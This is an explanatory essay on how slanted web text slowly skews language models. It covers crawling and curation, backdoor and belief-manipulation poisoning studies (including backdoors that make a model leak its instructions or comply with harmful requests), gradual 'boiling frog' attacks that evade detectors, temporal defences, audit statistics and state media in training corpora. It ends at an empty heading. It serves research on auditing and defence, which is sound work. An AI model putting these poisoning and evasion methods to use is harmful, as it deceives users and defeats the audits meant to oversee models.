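# Slow skewing of language models through biased training text: why it is hard to audit, how it spreads and how it can be detected

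## How web text becomes training data, and what slow skewing means

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, most of which developers copy from the public web. Along with grammar and facts, the model picks up the attitudes common in that writing. If nearly all the text it learned from about a company was admiring, its answers about that company will tend to be admiring too. Slow skewing happens when slanted text builds up on the web over months or years and skews the models that later learn from it. A skew is a lasting tilt, in one direction, in a model's answers to ordinary questions on some subject.

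Slow skewing is harder to trace to its cause than fast poisoning. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it kept learning from the people who talked to it. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down at once. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists Tay as a documented real-world case of poisoning. The cause was clear without an audit because the damage followed within a day. A slanted web page, by contrast, may take a year to reach a model and passes through several organisations first.

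### From a web page to a chatbot

Suppose a trade magazine posts an article comparing two makers of office printers. The magazine controls the wording and decides whether strangers may comment underneath. It also controls robots.txt, a small file listing the automated visitors that should stay away from the site. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) notes that this convention dates from 1994 and that compliance is voluntary, but cites evidence that the major AI crawlers generally respect it.

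A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Some developers run their own, and many rely on Common Crawl, a foundation that releases a dated collection of pages, called a crawl, roughly every month. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl took two weeks to gather and holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Only about a third of the addresses were new to Common Crawl, so an article that stays online can appear in many crawls. The crawler's operator decides when to fetch it and whether to fetch it again.

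Raw crawls are full of menus, spam and copies, so developers clean them up before training. This clean-up, called curation, consists of text extraction, filtering and deduplication. Most companies say little about how they do it, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes each step. The developers began with 104 crawls, the last from the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. Extraction software discarded the code of each page and kept the readable text. Filters then cut the collection to 38.8 billion documents by removing blocklisted spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, documents full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English.

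Deduplication cut the number again, to 9.7 billion. The software kept only the document with the latest crawl date from each group of nearly identical documents. If the magazine had revised its printer article a little at a time, the corpus would tend to hold only the final wording, and someone inspecting it afterwards would find no sign of the drift.

A classifier then scored each remaining document for quality. The developers had trained it to distinguish examples of good text, such as explanatory answers and chatbot conversations, from a sample of web text. They sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and decided how much to draw from each. The final training mix included text from 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the original number, though a great many of those removed were copies. Web pages made up 76% of the mix's 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments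 of words).

These filters test for spam, length, language and style, but not for whether an article is fair. A competent but slanted comparison of printers would pass as easily as a balanced one.

In principle the developer controls curation, but the tools it uses reflect other people's choices. A developer can start from a public corpus such as the one that *FineWeb2* (2025) describes, whose makers had already extracted and filtered the text of almost 100 crawls. It can also use an existing model to help filter text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes much the same sequence of steps on Common Crawl data up to October 2025, plus two quality filters that the developers built from Qwen models.

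Next, in pretraining, the model predicts each next token in the curated text, and training adjusts its internal numbers when the prediction is off. The resulting base model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers post-train it. They show it sets of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards the responses they want. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days, and the first round of post-training took about nine days.

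The developer runs both phases but has much more control over post-training, where the datasets are small enough for people to check. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, call pretraining data "to some degree unverifiable" because of its size. Removing an error found late is also expensive, since it may require pretraining the model from scratch.

An outsider who wants to influence the model has little direct control over a text after publishing it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) divides that control between site owners, crawl operators and model developers, and treats the survival of a planted text as a matter of probability. The same division makes auditing harder. The magazine may know who wrote the article, Common Crawl knows when it fetched the page, and the developer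 knows whether the text survived curation, but usually no one knows all three.

### Backdoors and skews

Data poisoning means putting text into training data in order to change how a model behaves. It can serve two rather different aims.

One is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and tried three backdoors, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with a harmful request. Without the trigger, the output of the models with the gibberish backdoor was indistinguishable from that of clean models. Backdoors are hard to find because the model looks normal to an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger.

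The other aim is a skew, which needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues call it "belief manipulation". In one of their examples, the planted text always favours HP printers over Epson printers. To test whether it has worked, they compare the probability the model gives to a sentence that praises HP at Epson's expense with the probability it gives to the same sentence with the names swapped. If the first is higher, the model leans towards HP. Graf and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on other pairs of rival companies, including Boeing and Airbus.

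A preference like this is hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues also tried to plant factual errors, such as the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, which anyone can check in an atlas. But "HP makes more reliable printers" is a reasonable answer to a customer's question, and so is the opposite. The bias becomes visible only over many questions, when the model keeps favoring one company. Even then, the evaluator has to decide how often the model should favor that company, and the right figure isn't half if the two companies are not quite equal.

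In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because it is "relatively straightforward to detect" in standard evaluations. This is a fair argument for subjects that evaluators already ask about. The report's example is sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, and a tester who suspects it knows which questions to ask. It is much less clear that anyone would think to test a model's opinion of printers. Even when a test detects a skew, it doesn't show where the skew came from or whether anyone intended it.

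### One skew, several possible causes

A crawl might contain 100 articles comparing printer makers A and B, with 50 favouring each. If an attacker adds 50 articles favouring A, the split becomes 100 to 50. The split would be the same if A's marketing department published 50 such articles for its customers. If half the sites favouring B instead block crawlers, the split becomes 50 to 25. In all three cases, two thirds of the articles favour A, and a model trained on them would probably end up with a similar skew.

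Skewing counts as data poisoning in the strict sense only when an attacker causes it, because NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied institutions that publish heavily for their own reasons, with governments as their main example. They describe the mechanism as similar to data poisoning, "although it does not necessarily require intent", and they believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. In their view, the argument also covers companies, interest groups, religious denominations and any other large institution that makes a lot of text easy to get.

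Attacks are also becoming harder to distinguish from marketing. In a 2025 blog post, Common Crawl itself urged businesses to make sure their content is in AI training data, so that people who ask AI assistants questions can still find those businesses. A firm that follows this advice intends to affect what models say, but few people would call it an attacker.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Publishers opt out for their own reasons, but as a side effect they shift the balance of the remaining text.

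An auditor who has only the text often cannot tell these causes apart. An article that an attacker commissioned can match one from a marketing department word for word. The address of the page may not help much either, because text gets copied from site to site. Waight and colleagues searched a Chinese-language training corpus for documents that share long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news domain. It is even harder to notice which articles are missing because their publishers opted out. Often the auditor cannot see the text at all, because developers do not usually share full details of what they trained on, as Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*.

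An auditor can answer part of the question by counting pages in a series of older crawls to see whether one side grew or the other shrank. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* to distinguish a surge of state-controlled pages from a later retreat of independent publishers. But to tell an attacker from a marketing department, the auditor needs evidence from outside the text, such as who paid for the articles or who registered the sites. The remedy depends on the cause of the skew. A developer can delete an attacker's articles once it has found them, but if the skew comes from publishers leaving, there are no such articles to delete.

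### How much text, and what happens to it next

Researchers usually state the size of a poisoning effort as a poison rate, the share of training tokens or examples that are poisoned. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a rate of 0.1%, or a billion poisoned tokens in every trillion. In the Olmo 3 mix, that would come to about 5.9 billion tokens, more than twice what Wikipedia and Wikibooks together contributed. The rate covers only text that survives curation, so it may differ a good deal from the share of slanted pages on the open web.

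For backdoors, the share of training data that is poisoned may not be the right measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the model or its training set. Banerjee and Aarne give the number as 250, for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The same may not hold for skews, because a backdoor's trigger is a rare string with nothing to compete against, while a slanted article about printers competes with every other article about printers.

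A slant can also enter a model through synthetic text, which developers now use for training. One model, the teacher, writes the text, and another, the student, learns from it. This is called distillation when the purpose is to copy the teacher's abilities. Teachers can also rewrite ordinary web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed the signal of cruder attacks, such as those meant to produce gibberish, but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims meant to shift a model's beliefs. A student could then learn the slant from sentences that have never appeared on any website, and a search of its training data for the original wording would find nothing.

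Three questions remain open. Why would a poisoning campaign, spread over months or years, be harder to audit than a single insertion of the same text? Does a skew disappear with the model that first learned it, or do student models and later generations inherit it? In practice, can detection find the documents responsible, or only show that a finished model leans one way?

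## Why a campaign that lasts years is harder to catch than a single attack

Suppose someone wants to publish 600 slanted articles about printers, either all in one week or ten a month for five years. A model that later learns from every crawl will see the same 600 articles either way, and may well pick up much the same skew. After a one-week burst, an auditor can compare the new crawl with the clean one from the month before and see a jump. After five years of steady publishing, last month's crawl is almost exactly as slanted as this month's, so the auditor would see almost no change between them.

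### One-off attacks leave something to check against

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider with little money could get material into public datasets. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who uses one has to download the pictures. This may happen years after the dataset's maintainer checked them, and by then a site may have a new owner and a different picture. The team estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large datasets. Other datasets copy a site such as Wikipedia on a schedule. If the copying happens just before editors undo vandalism, the vandalism stays in the copy permanently.

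Both problems have workable defences because a correct version exists to compare against. For the image lists, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. Anyone downloading the dataset then discards pictures that don't match their hashes. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted this check after the team contacted their maintainers. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back while trusted editors make corrections. Based on how fast editors undid bad edits in the past, waiting a day would catch about 90% of them, and waiting five minutes would catch 50%.

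These defences do little against slow slanting. A hash shows only that a text hasn't changed since someone recorded it, so an article that was slanted when it first appeared will always match its hash. A waiting period helps only if somebody recognises the problem during it. Carlini and colleagues concede that this may be difficult if an attacker "intentionally introduces imperceptible changes over time" that look valid to a human reviewer. They add that a general web crawl has no trusted "golden" snapshot to compare against, no curator who can spot malicious edits, and no realistic limit on how much an honest page might change between visits. They tentatively suggest trusting material only if it appears on many different websites. That would make a one-off attack harder, but a long campaign also produces wide repetition.

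### Boiling frogs

Security researchers were studying gradual poisoning well before large language models existed. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested it on software that watches an internet backbone for floods of hostile traffic. The software learned the main patterns in a week of traffic and raised an alarm when later traffic didn't fit them. Because normal traffic changes, its operators retrained it every week on the previous week's data, leaving out anything the detector had flagged. An attacker could therefore start with a little junk traffic and add slightly more each week until the detector treated a flood as normal. The researchers called this a "Boiling Frog" attack, after the folktale about a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

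Before any poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. When the attacker raised traffic on the target links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% after three weeks, and at 15% a week it missed more than 70%. To reach 50% within a single week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% at once. When growth was 5% a week or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic each week. At 15% growth it rejected much more at first, but after a month it had learned from enough bad traffic that its rejection rate fell to the same low level. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that giving the detector a more detailed model of normal traffic did not help.

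The detector was vulnerable because each week's version selected the training data for the next, so anything it missed became part of what the next version treated as normal. A developer who uses an existing language model to filter training text for the next one creates a similar loop, although a skewed filter would not necessarily favour text with the same slant.

Gradual poisoning doesn't always work. Rubinstein and colleagues also built a detector that relies on medians, which a minority of extreme values can't move very far, and found that poisoning had little effect on its model of normal traffic. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that a different type of detector, a neural network that keeps retraining on data from industrial control systems, was robust to poisoning. But Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, describe a gradual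 attack that gets past outlier detection in systems that estimate network distances between computers. The successful defenses are hard to apply to web text, at least those that limit the influence of extreme values, because a competent, slightly unfair article about printers isn't an extreme value.

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) showed that poison can build up without any visible effect. The researchers trained an image classifier for 20,000 steps, then fed it subtly altered pictures for another 1,000, choosing the alterations so that its accuracy stayed in the normal range. A single batch of unaltered pictures then cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Without the preparation, even a deliberately poisoned batch cut it only from 83.38% to 72.07%. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that the attack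 spreads its effect over many states of the model, so no single sample needs a conspicuous change.

Unlike a publisher of web pages, this attacker could adjust the poison to the model's current state. The attack also made the model collapse. Anyone would notice that collapse, though too late, but a skew causes none. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a slanted article works, but it does show that a model can pass its tests at every step while the data going into it is harmful. The harmful data also doesn't have to concern the affected subject. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) studied image models that learn one task after another and found that a small amount of poison in later tasks, around 1%, could make a model forget an earlier one. An auditor who inspected only the data for the forgotten task would find nothing wrong with it.

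### Measuring an attack in months instead of documents

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measures an attack by when it happened and puts no limit on how many samples it involves. Existing defences guarantee protection only up to some number of poisoned samples, often no more than 0.1% of the dataset. An attacker on the open web can always post more samples, but cannot gain more time as easily.

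Every sample gets a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. This might be the creation time in a company's own records, the upload date on someone else's website, or simply the day the collector first saw it. The poisoned samples are all those that the attacker inserted or removed. The model then has two measures:

earliness = (date collection ends) − (earliest birth date of any poisoned sample) + 1

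duration = (latest birth date of any poisoned sample) − (earliest birth date of any poisoned sample) + 1

If a campaign's first article appears in January 2024, its last appears in June 2025, and a developer stops collecting text in December 2025, the earliness is 24 months and the duration is 18 months. The "+ 1" includes both the first and last months in each count.

All this assumes that attackers can choose when to publish, and can hold back a clean text to release later, but cannot backdate this year's article to 2015. Whether that is true on the web depends on which date an auditor uses. A site owner can print any date on an article but can't control when Common Crawl first fetched it. The date must also belong to the text rather than the address, because an old address can serve new text, a weakness that Carlini and colleagues pointed out. Ordinary curation can also remove the earlier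 dates. Where deduplication keeps only the latest copy, as it did for Olmo 3, an auditor would think many articles, and any campaign behind them, were newer than they really were.

To test defences, Wang and Feizi used 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017, each labelled with its date and one of 41 categories, such as politics or travel. Their benchmark simulates a company that retrains its model every month and predicts the categories of that month's headlines using only earlier data. The first 36 months are used only for training, and the other 35 supply 91,329 test headlines. The score for a given limit on an attack's earliness or duration is the share of test headlines that the system classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly after any attack within that limit.

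In their own defence, temporal aggregation, the developer trains a new classifier each month on only the last *n* months of headlines, and the *k* newest classifiers vote on every prediction. If *n* is 1, a headline from March can influence only the March classifier. An attacker who started three months ago can have influenced at most three classifiers, however many headlines they planted, and the older classifiers can outvote those.

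With *n* = 1 and *k* = 24, the method gave a guarantee for a sizeable share of the headlines against attacks that had begun no more than 8 to 11 months earlier. The guarantee covered only 6 to 9 months when attacks were defined by duration, because a brief attack could fall anywhere in the two-year window and the guarantee has to hold for every position. Voting reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy was low to begin with, as a classifier trained on the latest month alone was right 54.09% of the time.

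### Why the guarantee stops at half the window

The limit follows from counting votes. Call the winning category W. If an attack began *t* months ago, the *t* newest classifiers may all be compromised, and in the worst case they all vote for the same rival. The prediction is safe if, among the remaining *k* − *t* classifiers,

votes for W ≥ votes for the rival + *t*

with one extra vote needed if the rival would win a tie. Now take the most favourable case, in which all the classifiers agreed on W. The older ones supply *k* − *t* votes for W and none for the rival, so the condition becomes *k* − *t* ≥ *t*, or *t* ≤ *k*/2. With 24 monthly classifiers, the longest earliness the method can ever certify is 12 months. It certifies nothing against a campaign that began before that.

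Disagreement among the classifiers shortens the guarantee further. If the six oldest of the 24 classifiers already preferred the rival label, the limit would drop from 12 months to six, which helps explain why the measured figures fall short of the maximum. Training each classifier on more months also shortens the guarantee, because a poisoned month then affects several classifiers. With *k* classifiers that each train on *n* months, the guarantee covers attacks lasting at most *k*/2 − *n* + 1 months. For 24 classifiers that each train on a full year of headlines, that is one month.

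Failing to get a certificate doesn't mean that an attack would succeed, because a real attacker might not manage to turn every classifier they reach. Adding more classifiers to the vote would help, but it soon becomes impractical. Covering a five-year campaign would take 120 monthly classifiers spanning ten years, and half of them would have no training data from the past five years. Wang and Feizi argue that time is a good measure of an attacker's effort because attackers can't travel back in time. That's reasonable for an attacker in a hurry, but the wait takes no extra effort from a government or company that has been publishing for a decade anyway.

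The method is designed for classifiers, and it isn't obvious how to adapt it to a chatbot. Voting requires a fixed list of options, so it could work for a forced choice between HP and Epson but not for a paragraph of advice. The expense of training many models is a bigger problem. Wang and Feizi limited it by giving all their classifiers the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa, and training only a small final layer on each month's headlines. Their guarantee covers the headlines but not the text RoBERTa learned from. If someone had poisoned that text, the poison would have reached all 24 classifiers at once. A chatbot developer who saved money the same way would also be sharing the base model, which is where slow slanting enters.

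The idea may be more useful to auditors than to developers. An auditor can use the classifiers' predictions alone to calculate how long ago an attack must have started to have changed the result. They could also train small language models on text from successive years and see when a preference first appears. They would need to sort the text by the date it was first seen, because most of the addresses in a monthly crawl are old.

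### How many questions it takes to see a small shift

Most outsiders can't train anything and have to question the finished models. They might ask two models for a recommendation many times, in many ways, and compare how often each one favours HP. The number of prompts needed for each model is roughly

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of answers that favour HP and *d* is the difference between them. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test catches a real difference of this size four times in five.

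Suppose a campaign raises the share from 50% by one percentage point with each release. Near 50%, the term in square brackets is about 0.5, so detecting the shift between two successive releases takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01², or about 39,200 prompts per model. After ten releases the total shift is ten points, and detecting it by comparing the newest model with the one from before the campaign takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.1², or about 392 prompts per model, a hundredth as many.

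A tester with 392 prompts per model would therefore probably detect a ten-point shift from the old reference model, but would flag a one-point step from the previous release only about 6% of the time, barely above the test's 5% false alarm rate. Ten releases could each pass an honest check against the one before, and the last would still be ten points from the original reference model.

Running 39,200 prompts is inexpensive, but writing that many independent questions about printers is hard. The questions need to be independent because a tester learns much less from twenty rewordings of one question than from twenty different questions. Asking both models the same questions helps because some of the variation between questions then cancels out.

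The calculation also assumes that the tester knows to ask about printers. Someone checking 1,000 subjects at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms. To keep the overall chance of any false alarm near 5%, they would need a much stricter threshold for each subject, which raises the number of prompts needed to detect a ten-point shift from 392 to about 1,200 per subject. That comes to 1.2 million prompts per model, which a large developer could afford but most outside auditors probably couldn't.

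### Baselines, drift, curation and archives

An old reference model makes the statistics easy, but the auditor has to find one that is old enough. As Carlini and colleagues point out, no crawl is certified clean. The auditor therefore can't be certain that any model predates every campaign, though I don't think this rules out the approach.

A comparison needs only a reference model that is less affected than the new one. If six points of a ten-point shift were already present in the reference model, the auditor would see only the remaining four and would need about 2,450 prompts per model instead of 392. The comparison fails if the campaign began before the earliest usable model was trained and has kept up a steady volume since, because both models then lean the same way. Models from other developers are a poor substitute because many were trained on the same crawls.

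Natural drift is a harder problem. Opinions about printers change as the printers themselves change, and models' answers shift between versions for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Rubinstein and colleagues found that six months of real network traffic varied so much that their detector couldn't work consistently from one week to the next, so they had to test the slow attack on simulated traffic that stayed stable. They wrote that a learner in changing conditions cannot distinguish "between benign data drift, and adversarial poisoning".

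Drift in the HuffPost headlines varied by subject. Classifiers trained on the latest month got 59.00% of world news headlines right, while those trained on the latest twelve months got only 25.56%. For travel headlines, training on twelve months worked better, at 62.26% against 52.30% for one month. Some of the drift is probably editorial, since most categories appeared in only some of the months. Still, an auditor should expect an old reference model to hold up much better on some subjects than on others.

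An auditor who tracks a model's answers for long enough can tell a steady campaign from random drift, but not from a real trend, such as one maker's printers gradually getting better. Suppose answers shift randomly by about two points per release, while a campaign pushes them one point per release in the same direction. The random shifts partly cancel, so after 16 releases they typically add up to about eight points, while the campaign has added 16. To rule out a real trend, however, the auditor needs evidence about the printers themselves.

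A change in how the developer filters text can shift the training data even if the web stays the same. For example, a quality filter might keep 30 of 100 articles favouring HP and 30 of 100 favouring its rival. If the developer switches to a filter that prefers longer explanations, it might keep 40 of the HP articles and 30 of the others, which raises HP's share of the surviving articles from 50% to 57%. An auditor with the raw crawls can partly control for this by running the same filter over all of them, so that any remaining change must come from the crawls. To learn what the model was trained on, the auditor would also need the developer's old filters and settings, which are available only if someone kept them.

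The live web is a bad record of its own past. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues rechecked a set of 3.3 million pictures that had been downloaded in 2018. They found 2.9 million still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. The changes may be as innocent as resizing or re-encoding, but an auditor who relied on live pages would be unable to verify two thirds of the collection. Dated crawls largely solve this problem for the pages they contain, but they don't cover the private crawls that some developers make. Older models can also be lost to auditors. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but if a company offers a model only through its own service, it can withdraw it at any time.

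### What a long campaign gives away

A campaign that runs for years also has to stay hidden for years. If there were a 2% chance each month that a journalist, a researcher or a disgruntled employee exposed it, the chance of exposure within three years would be about 52%. The 2% is only an illustration, and the chances in different months are unlikely to be independent, but a one-week attack plainly offers fewer opportunities. Wikipedia shows the effect on a small scale, with far more bad edits undone after a day than after five minutes. Wikipedia has editors looking for vandalism, however, and nobody patrols the whole web for unfair articles about printers. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, which lists contaminated training data among the possible results of AI-run influence campaigns, proposes

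The paper discusses "always-on" detection of coordinated activity on online platforms, mainly social media, but the same kind of monitoring could catch a publishing campaign at its source, before a crawler collects the text.

Exposing a campaign also helps auditors investigate its past. Each article has only a tiny influence on the model, so an auditor working backwards from a skewed answer has little to go on. Once someone has identified the sites behind the campaign, the auditor can search the dated crawls for the first month in which their pages appear. That month shows how early the campaign began and which older models are safe to use as references. If one of those models is still available, the auditor can run a comparison across the whole campaign with 392 prompts, instead of comparing neighbouring releases with 39,200.

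## State media in web crawls and chatbot answers

State media is easier to audit than a hidden campaign because researchers already know who publishes it, so they can search old crawls for pages from outlets such as Russia's RT and China's Xinhua. In other ways it resembles a long campaign, because governments have published it for decades, in large amounts and many languages, and usually for free. One 2026 study counts state media pages in twelve years of crawls, and another follows Chinese state text from a training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots.

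### Twelve years of crawls

Li and colleagues searched FineWeb, a public English corpus made from Common Crawl releases between mid-2013 and mid-2025, and its multilingual companion FineWeb2, which ends in mid-2024. They extracted every page whose address belonged to a state media outlet, which yielded 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

To label the outlets, the team used State Media Monitor, a database that sorts state and public media companies into seven levels based on their funding, ownership and governance, and editorial control. The team grouped the three most controlled levels as "controlled" and the other four as "independent". State media in this sense includes outlets with editorial independence, such as the BBC, as well as those without it, such as RT.

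A language model then suggested a web address for each outlet's stations and newspapers, and the researchers checked the suggestions by hand, producing a list of 1,183 addresses. Every page on a controlled outlet's site counts as controlled, whatever its subject. One sample article, from a South African site, announces an album by the singer Davido. The counts therefore measure how much text these outlets supply, and only indirectly how much propaganda.

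In the first English crawl, from 2013, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages. In the last, from mid-2025, they supplied 93%. It would be easy to conclude that authoritarian governments have flooded the web, but over the same period state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives each group's share of the whole crawl, in the last two rows here:

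| | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media as a share of all English pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets as a share of state media pages | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets as a share of all English pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets as a share of all English pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the crawl was only about a quarter higher in 2025 than in 2013, while independent outlets' share was about 95% lower. If independent outlets had kept their 2013 share, controlled outlets would have supplied about 45% of state media pages in 2025 instead of 93%.

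### Two jumps with different causes

The first jump came in 2016, when the controlled share rose from 36% to 60% between two crawls about a month apart. The share rose because the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. A change in which pages the crawler fetched seems more likely than governments doubling their output in a month. Li and colleagues attribute the jump only to "more" controlled content, but they warn that changes in what a crawl covers can affect the trend.

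For the next seven years the controlled share moved between about 52% and 71%. It then rose from 70% to 81% around the turn of 2023–24, and from 82% to 93% in the first half of 2025. This time the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues infer from the page counts that publishers were opting out of web crawlers. This fits the earlier finding by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues that reputable news sites bar AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. An auditor could test the inference by checking whether each missing outlet changed its robots.txt file shortly before its pages vanished.

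Waight and colleagues suggest an economic reason for the imbalance. State-owned outlets have not faced the financial pressure that weakened the press in democracies, so they have less need for paywalls. Commercial publishers want payment for their work, and some, including the New York Times, have sued AI companies over its use.

Both jumps are large enough that an auditor could see them by comparing neighbouring crawls, if the auditor separated controlled outlets from independent ones. The total amount of state media fell for a long time after early 2017, so an auditor who tracked only that total would probably have stopped worrying.

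Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, which prevents rating changes from creating a trend but gives some outlets a status they didn't have at the time. State Media Monitor rated the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, as independent until 2024 and as controlled in 2025. A Voice of America page from 2013 therefore counts as controlled, and the United States supplies more English state media pages than any other country. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%, so the choice of ratings year changes the share a good deal but not the overall pattern.

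The 93% also applies only to the newest crawl, so a developer who trains on every crawl gets a mixture of all the years. Independent outlets' old articles are still in the old crawls, often many times, because FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. The 79 million English articles in the dataset come from only 21 million different web addresses. If opting out skews models, the effect should be strongest for recent events, since the older crawls contain nothing about them.

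### Small languages and one-sided subjects

Some languages have much less other text to dilute state media. Li and colleagues found that state media outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In both languages, about 60% of the state media pages came from controlled outlets, and most of the rest came from unrated outlets. Controlled outlets therefore supplied at least 10% of all Uyghur pages and nearly 5% of all Belarusian ones.

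A small amount of text can make up such a share. The Uyghur collection has 166,000 pages, so a tenth of it is about 17,000. RT alone contributed more than 100,000 different English articles to the dataset, but they are a tiny fraction of the English web. A large share of state media isn't always a bad sign. Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, has nearly the same share as Belarusian, but all of it comes from independent outlets.

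One government can dominate state media coverage of a subject, even in English. Li and colleagues compared state-controlled outlets from Russia and Ukraine and found 215,984 English articles from the Russian side and 4,066 from the Ukrainian. They used a language model to extract factual statements from the articles and grouped them into 1,476 topics, of which more than 1,100 contained statements from Russian outlets only. On most topics concerning Crimea, the Russian share was 95–99%. Russian articles described the peninsula as having "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones described an annexation. The comparison leaves out the private press, so it doesn't show the overall mix of text about Crimea that a model would be trained on.

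The team also tested what happens when a chatbot looks up state media while answering. They asked four models which country owns each of 251 disputed territories, and supplied articles from the claimants' state media. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 set-ups and rose in only two. State media can skew answers faster this way than through training, but the models were already old, GPT-4o among them, and the test did not measure what a model keeps from its training data.

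### Copied text that a blocklist would miss

Counting pages by web address finds state media text only on the outlets' own sites. By this method, state media supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb2. Waight and colleagues, in a *Nature* paper published in May 2026, searched for state media wording instead and found a share about eight times as large. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different corpora and use different definitions of state media.

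The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that ran between 2012 and 2022 because the central government had issued a script. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and shows approved news. The researchers compared both with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl.

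The researchers scored each pair of documents by how many five-word sequences the two shared, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), and counted scores of 0.2 or above as matches. To check whether matches near that threshold were real, two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 and judged whether one text had copied the other or both had copied a third. One found copying in 85.6% of the pairs and the other in 94.8%.

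The matching documents numbered 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall figure. A model trained on this corpus would therefore be exposed to the state's wording most often on political subjects, where the state cares most about how things are described.

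The researchers also found that matched documents were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence, because it counts matched text copied anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text only on its own site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

The researchers calculated the 12% from known government or news domains by checking each match's address against government domains and a list of 3,383 Chinese news sites. The ten domains with the most matches included several state outlets, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matched documents shared only some passages with the state text rather than reprinting it in full, often because a crawled page combined several unrelated items. According to the researchers, state text enters the corpus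 when crawlers collect newspapers that have to carry the scripts and, probably more often, when official phrasing spreads across the Chinese internet to all sorts of sites.

A developer who tried to remove propaganda by blocking every government and news site on the researchers' list would miss about 88% of the matched documents. The block would also remove 7.64% of all the Chinese documents, and because matched documents are so rare, only about one in 38 of those removed would contain the matched text. The list is probably incomplete, so a better one would catch more, but it would have to include biotech companies and fiction sites to catch most of the matched documents.

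Searching for the wording works better, but it requires a copy of the original. Waight and colleagues had one because earlier research had identified the scripts. An auditor looking for an unknown campaign has no such copy and would need some other way to recognise propaganda by its content.

### Whether commercial models learned the text

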